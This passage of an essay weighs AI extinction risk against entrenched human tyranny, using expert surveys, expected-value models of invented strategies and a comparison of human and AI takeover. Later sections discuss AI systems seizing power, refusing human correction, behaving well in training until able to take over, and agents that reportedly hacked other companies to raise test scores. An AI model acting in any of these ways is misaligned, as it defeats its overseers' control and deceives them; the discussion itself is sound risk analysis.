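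Individual estimates cover almost the whole scale. Grey and Segerie list the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared the reasoning of these two, among others. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear with each new danger, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

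Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern among the podcast's guests, who disagreed about existential risk mainly because of their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less because of their values. Better evidence could therefore in principle narrow the range of estimates. For now, an average of them mostly reflects how many people with each theory happened to answer.

### Both dangers in one study

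For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked the same panel of 272 experts from 37 countries about both kinds of danger. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

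For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The experts assessed each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

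| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The gap between the estimates for dangerous capabilities and power centralisation is too small to mean much. The 95% confidence intervals under business as usual are 16.9% to 26.4% and 12.1% to 24.8%, and they cover only the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the chance that the whole panel is wrong. The panel expected mitigations to cut both risks by a little under half, but Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these measures short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have had different policies in mind. One participant called power centralisation perhaps the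 most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The categories are also broader than tyranny and extinction. Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could expect catastrophic inequality without expecting tyranny. Dangerous capabilities include helping people do harm, for example by designing a biological weapon, and a weapon that killed two million people would count as a catastrophe even though almost all of humanity would survive.

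### Why the figures cannot sit side by side

The 23% for tyranny and the 5% for extinction come from different questions, so they don't show that tyranny is more than four times as likely. The 23% applies only to a future in which alignment has been solved, which rules out most of the ways AI might kill everyone by escaping control. The 5% has no such condition. It also covers permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who feared an everlasting dictatorship could have included it, and some of the "extinction" figure may be tyranny. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also fall under the researchers' question, but not under nonplus's, because no group of 25 people would be in charge.

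The threshold for catastrophe affects the estimates even more. In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Forecasting tournaments have used thresholds as high as 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that the resulting estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also concede that their own scale may be uneven, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

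Estimates also differ between groups of respondents. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the researchers' survey, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, but the question's wording and answer format also differed, and more than two years had passed since the survey. The Delphi panel was also partly self-selected, and its members rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In one large tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

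### From a conditional estimate to an unconditional one

Converting nonplus's conditional 23% into an overall probability requires estimates for the futures it leaves out. Suppose there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 60% chance that researchers have solved alignment. Suppose also that the chance of tyranny is 2% if superintelligence arrives with alignment unsolved, because a would-be dictator would probably lose control of the AI too, and 5% if superintelligence does not arrive this century. These four numbers are invented for illustration.

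| Future | Its probability | Chance of tyranny in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, alignment solved | 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% | 23% | 11.04% |
| Superintelligence, alignment unsolved | 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% | 2% | 0.64% |
| No superintelligence this century | 20% | 5% | 1.00% |
| All futures | 100% | | 12.68% |

The unconditional chance is about 13%, a little over half the published 23%. It would be about 7% with a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 30% chance of solving alignment, and about 20% if those chances were 95% and 90%. All three calculations use the 23%, which is largely a gut estimate. A lower chance of solving alignment reduces the result but raises the risk of extinction, so the two estimates are not independent.

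If the probability of tyranny is 7% to 20%, and that of extinction is between the tournament's 3% and the researchers' mean of 16%, then extinction could be anywhere from about a seventh as likely as tyranny to more than twice as likely. The evidence is too weak to show which risk is greater, but it does support giving each a probability between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent. Some decision rules can work with ranges that rough.

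Choosing between Central and Several also requires knowing how much each strategy would change the risks. In the invented example, Central's extinction risk is 7 percentage points lower than Several's, and its tyranny risk is 12 points higher. Neither the researchers' survey nor the Delphi study had respondents compare a single project with several. An overall forecast such as nonplus's depends on which strategy the forecaster expects governments to follow.

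## Comparing the strategies by expected value

Comparing the strategies by expected value requires only an estimate of both risks for each strategy, plus the relative value of tyranny, *v*.

Let *E* be a strategy's probability of extinction and *T* its probability of entrenched tyranny. The probability of a free future is what remains, 1 − *E* − *T*. Extinction is worth 0, tyranny is worth *v* and a free future is worth 1, so the strategy's expected value is

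(1 − *E* − *T*) + *vT*

For Central this comes to 0.75 + 0.20*v*, and for Several it comes to 0.80 + 0.08*v*.

### The exchange rate

Moving one percentage point of probability from a free future to extinction loses 0.01. Moving a point from tyranny to a free future gains 0.01 × (1 − *v*). So a strategy with more extinction risk and less tyranny risk is the better one only if

extra extinction risk < (1 − *v*) × cut in tyranny risk

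The *exchange rate*, 1 − *v*, is the number of extra percentage points of extinction risk worth accepting to remove one percentage point of tyranny risk. It is 0.1 if tyranny is nearly as good as freedom (*v* = 0.9) and 1 if tyranny is as bad as extinction (*v* = 0).

Choosing Several over Central adds 7 points of extinction risk and removes 12 points of tyranny risk. The strategies tie when 7 = 12 × (1 − *v*), which gives *v* = 5/12, or about 0.417. Several is better below that value and Central is better above it.

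| *v* | Exchange rate | Central | Several | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.930 | 0.872 | Central |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.840 | Central |
| 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.833 | Tie |
| 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.800 | Several |
| −1 | 2 | 0.550 | 0.720 | Several |

A mistake about *v* matters little near the value where the two strategies tie. Choosing Several when *v* is really 0.5 loses 0.01 in expected value, the equivalent of one percentage point of extinction risk, while choosing Central when *v* is really −1 loses 0.17.

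The break-even value depends only on the differences between the strategies' risks. If both strategies had 10 more points of extinction risk, it would still be 0.417. But if Several removed only 8 points of tyranny risk instead of 12, the break-even value would fall to 0.125. If it removed fewer than 7, Several would be better only if tyranny were worse than extinction.

### Putting survival first

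Some people who care about the very long run would skip this calculation and choose whichever strategy makes extinction least likely. The forum post *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* sets out their argument. The future has enormous expected value if we survive this century and almost none if we don't, so the value of any measure is roughly proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving under Central and an 88% chance under Several, so they would choose Central whatever *v* is.

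The first premise can be true on average even if some futures in which we survive are dreadful. The second is open to doubt because another civilisation might take our place. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos at about 50%. If those civilisations were as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems, and a tyranny that kept half the value of a free future could be worse than extinction. This matters less if AI causes the extinction, because the surviving AI would plausibly keep the aliens out.

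Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, as the post points out, because a measure can also change how good the future is if we survive. MacAskill therefore multiplies two factors, *Surviving* (the chance of getting through this century) and *Flourishing* (the expected value of the future if we do). At *v* = 0, Central has a 95% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 0.789 on average, for an expected value of 0.75. Several has an 88% chance and a surviving future worth 0.909, for an expected value of 0.80. Putting survival first means comparing only the 95% and the 88%, which favors Central even though Several has the higher expected value.

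In their technical supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell count any future within a tenth of a percentage point of worthless as a failure to survive. A tyranny at *v* = 0 therefore lowers Surviving, while one at *v* = 0.5 lowers Flourishing. Counting a tyranny under one factor rather than the other does not change their product.

A hypothetical case in *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) shows how the survival-first rule can lead to the worse choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but its authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The survival-first rule favours the government, and so does Bostrom's maxipok rule, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. But if survival without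 the government is worth 1, the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, because it adds 0.01 by removing the extinction risk and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse.

The same split applies to the running example. At *v* = 0.5, choosing Central over Several gains 0.067 through survival and loses 0.057 through the lower value of the surviving future. The net gain is only about 0.01, so counting the survival gain alone would make Central look almost seven times as advantageous as it is.

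To rescue the argument, its supporters need to add the premise that, if we survive, the future will have much the same value whatever we do. That would be true if the effects of everything except extinction faded over time. MacAskill and Assadi also examine a premise they call Dichotomy, that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Bostrom has suggested one reason to believe this, that any sufficiently good civilisation might drift towards the best one. But an immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. Groups with different values might also divide up the resources of space, and the total value could then fall anywhere between the two extremes.

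Dichotomy alone wouldn't favor Central anyway. If tyranny counts as a worthless future, Several has the better chance of avoiding catastrophe, at 80% to Central's 75%. Central does better only if tyranny counts as an excellent future.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects the related view that aligned AI would solve our other problems, so everything depends on whether researchers align it. A takeover by the people who control an aligned superintelligence is one of the problems that would remain.

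Supporters of survival first can also appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, since survivors could later correct our mistakes. The essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, which discusses futures full of suffering, argues that this helps only if the people in charge are thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course, and that most bad futures are already unlikely when such people are in charge. The objection also applies to an entrenched tyranny, where the tyrant would decide whether to change course.

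A better defence of concentrating on survival applies when survival is very unlikely. If extinction is 99% likely, the few worlds where we survive are strange, such as ones where terrorists wrecked the data centres or civilisation collapsed. Such worlds are hard to plan for, and the upheaval that saved humanity may also wipe out whatever we did to improve its future. The forum post gives the example of shifting power from AI companies to governments, which might help if we survived because governments turned out unusually sane, but might do harm if we survived because they started a nuclear war. These are good reasons for someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy to concentrate on survival. They are much weaker if the chance of extinction is 88% or 95%, because most of the surviving worlds are then ordinary.

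Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* argues more modestly that a 10% chance of a flourishing future might not mean that the outcome depends on what we do. It might instead reflect about a 90% chance that the cause is hopeless and a 10% chance that success is fairly certain, in which case our efforts hardly matter. Allowing for this possibility makes work on flourishing look about half as promising in Forethought's model. If a similar doubt halved the tyranny risk that Several removes, from 12 points to 6, the break-even value would drop to about −0.17. But survival may be just as predetermined. Forethought's rule of thumb is to work on the problem whose difficulty you know better, and that may not be survival, because estimates of extinction risk differ so widely.

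Preventing extinction may also be worth less than the average future would suggest. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is therefore worth 10%. But if we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, so the future we have saved is worth only 1.9% on average. The formula for Central and Several gives every free future the same value, so it may overstate the benefit of Central's lower extinction risk.

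### When a free future is far from ideal

Here, a free future has a value of 1, even if it is far from the best possible one. MacAskill instead assigns 1 to the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and he expects the future to fall below 0.1 on that scale even if we survive.

His reason, developed with Fin Moorhouse, is that one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent civilisation. For example, people might be rich, happy and free but still mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. In a simple model, the future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of several independent factors, and its value is the product of those scores. With five factors, each equally likely to land anywhere in that range, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03.

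Suppose a free future would reach a tenth of what is possible, and a tyranny would reach a twentieth. Since *v* compares the tyranny with the free future we would otherwise get, *v* is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, and Central is slightly better even though the tyranny wastes 95% of humanity's potential. Using 0.05 for *v*, without converting between the scales, would give 0.760 for Central and 0.804 for Several, and wrongly favor Several.

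Flaws that both futures share therefore do not affect the comparison. If free citizens would treat digital minds as badly as a tyrant would, that would be terrible, but it would not be a reason to prefer freedom. Only losses specific to tyranny lower *v*, and these could include a reduced chance of an outstanding outcome. If the free future's average of 0.1 came from a one in ten chance of the best future and otherwise nothing, and a tyranny had only a one in a hundred chance, *v* would be 0.1.

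The low value of ordinary free futures also suggests that improving them could matter more than reducing either risk. With an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, eliminating the risk to survival would gain 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future ideal would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. MacAskill puts the two kinds of work "in the same ballpark" rather than concluding that improving the future should come first, because improving it is probably harder.

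### Tiny chances of enormous value

A very unlikely outcome can decide an expected value comparison if it is valuable enough, a problem that philosophers call fanaticism. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in our solar system. The alternative to a guarantee of this utopia might be a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across all 10<sup>22</sup> or so star systems that humanity could reach, and extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, the gamble is worth roughly 10<sup>17</sup> times as much as the guarantee, yet few people would want to take it.

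The problem can arise even in the running example, where the probabilities are far from tiny, because *v* is an average over possible rulers. Suppose *v* would be 0.5 under almost any ruler, but there is a one in a thousand chance of a sadist whose reign would be a thousand times as bad as a free future is good. This remote possibility lowers the average to about −0.5, which switches the choice from Central to Several.

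One reply is that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point a bigger or happier civilisation adds almost nothing. This rules out gambling on the near-best future, but MacAskill and Assadi find serious problems with it. The amount of good an act does today would depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared. And if the universe already contains a great many civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly. Value would rise almost linearly over such a small range, so the limit would make little practical difference.

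A limit on goodness doesn't help with the sadist either. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so it is hard to believe that badness also has a limit. If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, even a minuscule chance of the worst possible future could make the expected value of human survival negative.

Others would give up expected value. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that even people who accept longtermist values may give worse outcomes more weight than expected value does, which would make the sadist count for more. For those who keep expected value, the best remedy is to calculate *v* with and without the extreme cases. If the better strategy changes, the choice depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well, and a single average would hide that.

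### A scale without a unit

The method needs only two fixed points, extinction and a free future, just as a temperature scale needs only the freezing and boiling points of water. This answers a different objection, that *v* is meaningless because there is no unit for measuring the value of a civilisation. If a gamble between a free future and extinction is exactly as good as certain tyranny, *v* is the probability of the free future in that gamble. (If tyranny is worse than extinction, *v* comes instead from a gamble between tyranny and a free future that is exactly as good as certain extinction.) John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose rankings of gambles satisfy a few conditions can represent them with numbers in this way.

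One of the conditions is that the person can rank every pair of options. On some moral views, this is impossible because a few outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Someone with such a view may be able to say only that *v* lies within a range. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 is still enough to choose Central, but the method gives no answer for a range of 0.2 to 0.6, because that range includes the break-even value.

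The lack of a unit causes more trouble for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose you are 90% confident in a theory on which *v* is 0.6, and 10% confident in one on which it is −3. If the gap between extinction and a free future is equally large on both theories, the average *v* is 0.24 and Several is better. Another method instead equalizes the gap between each theory's best and worst outcomes. If extinction, tyranny and a free future are the only outcomes, that gap is 1 on the first theory and 4 on the second, so every value on the second theory is divided by four. The average *v* is then about 0.50, and Central is better. MacAskill and Assadi list several such methods and report no consensus on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. Setting extinction at 0 and a free future at 1 on every theory is a substantive moral assumption for an undecided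 person, though it is harmless for someone who holds a single theory.

### A third strategy

Even a perfect comparison of two strategies is of little use if it leaves out a better third one. One strategy *dominates* another if it makes neither extinction nor tyranny more likely and makes at least one of them less likely. We can reject a dominated strategy without estimating *v*, as long as both tyranny and extinction are worse than a free future.

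Suppose a third strategy keeps several projects but adds strong safeguards, and has a 4% risk of extinction and a 7% risk of tyranny (these numbers are also invented). Its expected value is 0.89 + 0.07*v*, which is 0.89 at *v* = 0 and 0.925 at *v* = 0.5. It dominates both Central and Several, so the choice among the three no longer depends on the exchange rate.

A strategy can also be the best of the three without dominating the others. With a 7% risk of extinction and a 10% risk of tyranny, the third strategy would be worse than Central on extinction and worse than Several on tyranny. It would still have the highest expected value for any *v* between −1.5 and 0.8, a range that covers most of the disagreement about tyranny.

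MacAskill suggests that such a strategy might require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, have armies buy their AI from more than one supplier, and use strict security to limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its models. The same security would make the models harder for a reckless rival to steal. MacAskill also favours the kind of guarantees to rival countries that Forethought recommends for a single project. He warns that he has not examined these ideas in depth, and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

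Expected value can rank any number of strategies, so the possibility of a third is an objection only to treating Central and Several as the only two. But a government that attempts a third strategy with a 4% risk of extinction and a 7% risk of tyranny may fail to carry it out. Suppose failure means a disorderly race with a 25% risk of extinction and a 15% risk of tyranny. At *v* = 0.5, success is worth 0.925 and failure 0.675, while Central is worth 0.85. The attempt is then better than Central only if it has more than a 70% chance of success.

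## How bad entrenched tyranny would be

The choice between Central and Several depends on whether *v*, the relative value of tyranny, is above or below about 0.417. Estimating *v* requires asking what life would be like under rulers whose AI did all the work and enforced all the orders. This section assumes that the regime is permanent; whether it would last is a separate question.

### What people would lose

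Subjects might live worse than free people would. Even if they lived well, they would lose their freedom and political standing. Nobody would have to listen to them, and they would keep their homes and rights only as long as the ruler allowed it. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views, justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves, so losing them would be bad even for contented subjects. The ruler might also do little good with resources that a free civilisation would otherwise have used, and these could eventually include other star systems.

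Suppose that 0.4 of a free future's value comes from the welfare of ordinary people, 0.2 from their freedom and standing, and 0.4 from whatever else civilisation does with its resources. The table applies these weights to three rulers. All the numbers are invented.

| Ruler | Welfare of subjects | Freedom and standing | Other use of resources | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people rich but powerless | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
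| Indifferent | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cruel | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |

The first ruler gives everyone a palace but doesn't let them vote, and puts a quarter of the remaining resources to good use. The indifferent ruler lets people live on leftover resources and does nothing worthwhile with the rest. The cruel ruler uses the surplus to make people suffer.

A regime's value depends as much on the weights as on the ruler. For someone who puts 0.9 on welfare and 0.1 on standing, the first ruler's regime is worth 0.9. For someone who puts 0.9 on the use of resources and splits the rest evenly, it is worth only 0.275. These two people could agree on every fact about the regime and still choose opposite strategies. They disagree largely about how much future lives count, which is a question in population ethics.

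### The case for a moderate loss

Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that most tyrants hurt people in order to get something. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. Russian nobles lived off their serfs' labour and would have become poor if they had freed them. A ruler with an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would gain nothing from anyone's poverty, and could make every subject richer than a king by giving one order. The ruler wouldn't need to be unusually generous to do so. Most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing, and this ruler would have to give up almost nothing.

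Herd also blames fear and ignorance for much of the harm. Many monarchs faced torture and death if they lost power, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear. In one Soviet region, a party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks an honest and extremely competent AI adviser would prevent such blunders. He also expects the typical ruler, with no rivals to fear, to become a better person over the decades, and concludes that "secure power probably purifies". He gives one person's permanent control of superintelligence a 90–99% chance of turning out well, and puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%.

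Herd acknowledges that these figures are guesses, and his knowledge of Russian serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models. No ruler has ever had secure, absolute power, so nobody can directly check claims about such a ruler's psychology. The nearest comparison may be people who are rich and safe, and a reader of Herd's debate with the pseudonymous cousin_it doubts that they offer much hope. Comfort often makes people complacent, and people tend to grow morally when something has gone wrong in their lives. A three-year-old who got every wish from an AI, and faced difficulties only on request, probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult.

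*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post from April 2026, applies similar reasoning to a living autocrat. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if they knew everything relevant and had thought it over at length. According to the post, autocrats do much of what they do to stay in power, and reaching the top takes far more competence than wickedness. The author guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, but argues that such a man still has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty. The author adds in the discussion that most people want children and grandchildren, and that this desire alone would eventually fill the cosmos with life.

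Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the possibility that people under good conditions come to understand what makes the future valuable and want to pursue it. If they do, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. The loss from tyranny could then be very small, with *v* close to 1. But this argument is mainly about what a ruler would want after reflection, and a real tyrant might never reflect, since nobody could make him.

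### Who seizes power, and what they need from others

People who seize power are unlikely to be typical. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without scruple), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They find signs of these traits in many dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Hitler ordered that the executions of men who had plotted to kill him be filmed. People with such traits often crave power and may be better at getting it.

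Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider long-term risks is fairly weak. Historians may also look harder for vices in leaders who did great harm. Some autocrats, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, governed comparatively well. But screening candidates to lead a project like Central would be difficult, because the most dangerous people have a strong incentive to hide their malevolence, and clever ones can lie on personality tests.

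How bad a tyranny would be also depends on how the tyrant gains power. Someone who plans a coup has already shown a willingness to break the law and risk other people's lives, unlike an elected leader who inherits control of a national project. 80,000 Hours says someone might even take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI, though it doesn't think this is likely. The average ruler under Central could therefore be better than the average successful plotter, so *v* should reflect how each strategy might produce a tyrant.

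In the 2026 debate with Herd about the dangers of AI that answers to only a few people, cousin_it puts less weight on the ruler's character. Leopold II was good to the Belgians while he brutalised the Congolese, so the difference came not from his personality but from the Congolese having far less power against him. Being useless to the powerful doesn't protect people either, since Native Americans fared terribly even though the early United States did not need their labour.

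Herd replies that settlers wanted Native American land, whereas a ruler with galaxies to use would not need to take anything from anyone. But cousin_it points out that a ruler that rich could create new favourites and discard the old ones. If several overlords compete, those who devote the fewest resources to their subjects are likely to win. Herd's argument is therefore weaker for a clique whose members might turn on each other than for a single ruler without rivals.

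Another reader objects to Herd's account of motives, arguing that someone who hurts others whenever it brings a little profit or pleasure is evil in the ordinary sense, and that the practical reasons past torturers had are no comfort. Herd answers that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough when kindness requires them to give up almost nothing. This is a fair answer about food, medicine and housing, but it works less well for freedom and social standing. A ruler who enjoys obedience can get it only from people who have to obey, and more wealth doesn't make obeying less of a burden on them.

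A selfish ruler could also waste nearly everything beyond Earth. One reader of the post about Putin imagines a ruler who stores most of the reachable resources to prolong his own life and keeps only a "small bubble" of people around him. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a reason to expect such waste. It estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is about 10,000 to a million, leaving aside the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of those who seize it.

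The essay's simple model has two small groups: "bodhisattvas", who have the right moral starting point, reflect well and are strongly committed to doing good, and rivals, who want distant resources for something else. The value of the future is *B*/(*R* + *B*), where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals in power. If nobody in power belongs to either group, the resources go to waste. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to each group. A million powerholders would include about 100 of each, and the future would get about half of the possible value. One ruler picked at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, so *v* would be about 0.0002. With 25 rulers it would be about 0.005.

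These tiny values apply only if distant resources are almost all that matters. They also assume that rulers don't become deeply compassionate with time and good advice, though Herd expects they will.

### Worse than extinction

A bad enough ruler would make *v* negative. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the most worrying rulers as those who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. By the essay's own classification, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The count excludes accidental famines because they reveal little about what rulers want, and rulers' wishes will matter more once AI can carry them out.

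This is a serious problem for Herd's account. A ruler who is secure and well advised might become less fearful and ignorant, but a fanatic may regard doubt as a sin and want an AI that defends the faith. The essay also argues that the torture in Nazi, Stalinist and Khmer Rouge camps often went beyond what deterrence or interrogation required. If so, some of those in charge thought their victims deserved to suffer, and they would have had no reason to stop once their power was secure.

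The essay includes a survey about eternal punishment of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. Some respondents agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" as the right length of extreme punishment for the worst people, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. People who gave all three answers made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

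Answering an online survey is very different from creating a hell. The questions were abstract, the samples were not representative, and many people answered inconsistently. But suppose that only one in ten of those respondents would create one if they had the power (an invented figure). A ruler drawn from these samples would then have a roughly 1% to 2.5% chance of creating a hell, which is within Herd's range for a horrible outcome. In the survey, support for creating a hell was also modestly correlated with sadism and fanaticism, so people who fight their way to power might be more dangerous than the average respondent.

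How bad entrenched tyranny would be depends on the number of victims. The post about Putin argues that a vengeful ruler would do more harm than good only by creating new people to torture. Keeping one hated enemy in agony forever would be monstrous, but the harm would be small compared with the good of a flourishing galaxy. Making trillions of copies of that enemy to torture would require a much stranger mind. The post also argues that beings made to serve a purpose probably wouldn't suffer, just as the most efficient way to produce meat would be to grow fat and muscle without a conscious cow.

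The argument about cows fails if the tyrant is a sadist, because suffering would then be the purpose. A reader makes this point about people who enjoy cruelty towards a despised group, and thinks Putin controlling AGI would be worse than extinction in expectation.

Someone who accepts Herd's whole account of human nature, including its optimistic probabilities, could still prefer Several because a rare tyrant could create so much suffering. Assume that every ruler who isn't horrible is worth 0.8, another invented figure. With a 5% chance of a horrible ruler, *v* falls below 0.417 if that reign would be more than about seven times as bad as a free future is good. The threshold is about three times as bad with a 10% chance, and about 38 times as bad with a 1% chance.

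### Would an AI ruler be better?

Avoiding human tyranny is less attractive if the alternative is an AI takeover. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup analysis, compares the two in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) and leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad.

Davidson first compares AI systems with a randomly chosen person, and expects the AI systems to live up to human moral standards better. Humans fall far short of those standards, partly because evolution favoured selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it. Developers can reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can watch their behaviour much more closely than any parent or police force watches people.

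But the right comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power. AI values are much more uncertain than human ones, and this can reverse the result. Imagine that moral character follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI. Suppose that only those who score below −2 would seize power. The average human usurper would then score about −2.4 and the average AI usurper about −3.6, although AI is better on the whole. (The numbers are invented, but Davidson draws a graph with the same lesson.)

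Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because seizing power is less a sign of bad long-term goals than of disregard for laws and other people's freedom or, in an AI, of failure to accept correction from humans. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to teach the AI to accept correction, but they might still have given it fairly good values. A human takeover probably selects for narcissists and psychopaths, and humans are more prone to sadism and revenge than AIs. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human would, though a human who took its advice could avoid them too.

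He has doubts of his own, because future AI systems may do most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward getting things done and have little to do with kindness. An AI trained that way might fill the future with efficient activity of almost no value to anyone. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 to improve their test scores make this worry seem less remote than when he wrote.

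Readers raised stronger objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One, evhub, thinks that Davidson is right only if alignment is easy, and that if it is hard, an AI takeover becomes both more likely and worse. Another argues that good behaviour in training shows very little, since a capable AI with any goal would behave well until it could take over. Training can also instil the wrong goal by accident. For example, one system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Even if AI cares about things humans can recognise, as Davidson expects, its goals could still be worthless.

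An AI takeover also seems more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone. Most human desires, even cruel ones, involve other people, so a dictator has some reason to keep them alive. A reader replied that a dictator might come to prefer AI companions, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had not needed anyone's cooperation. That is possible, but it requires an unusually murderous human, whereas an AI could cause extinction just by using the planet for something else. After reading Davidson's arguments, one reader thought human takeover would probably be better.

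### Fearing both kinds of takeover

The comparison affects the choice of strategy even for someone who wants neither kind of ruler. Let *a* be the average value of an AI takeover on the same scale as *v*, and widen the extinction column for Central and Several to cover all AI takeovers, including those that spare humanity. Several is then better whenever

*v* < (5 + 7*a*)/12

If an AI takeover is as bad as extinction, *a* is 0 and the break-even value of *v* is still 0.417. If *a* is 0.3, the break-even value rises to about 0.59. If Davidson is right that AI rule would be at least as good as human tyranny, Several is better for every *v* below 1, because its chance of some kind of takeover is 20%, compared with 25% for Central. The case for Central therefore depends on AI takeover being substantially worse than tyranny, as it would be if most AI takeovers killed everyone.

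The value of a safety measure also depends on whether it prevents a takeover or only changes who takes over. Suppose a free future has a value of 1, tyranny has a value of *v* = 0.3, and AI takeover has a value of *a* = 0.1. Turning 10 percentage points of AI takeover risk into tyranny risk raises expected value by 0.02, while turning them into a chance of a free future raises it by 0.09. Making an AI obey its owner perfectly may achieve only the smaller gain, unless something also limits what the owner can order.

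Some measures avoid the trade-off. The strict security from the third strategy works against both kinds of takeover. Developers could also train AI systems to have good values, in case training them to accept correction fails. Davidson suggests training programming agents alongside simulated colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how the agents treat them.

### The range of defensible values

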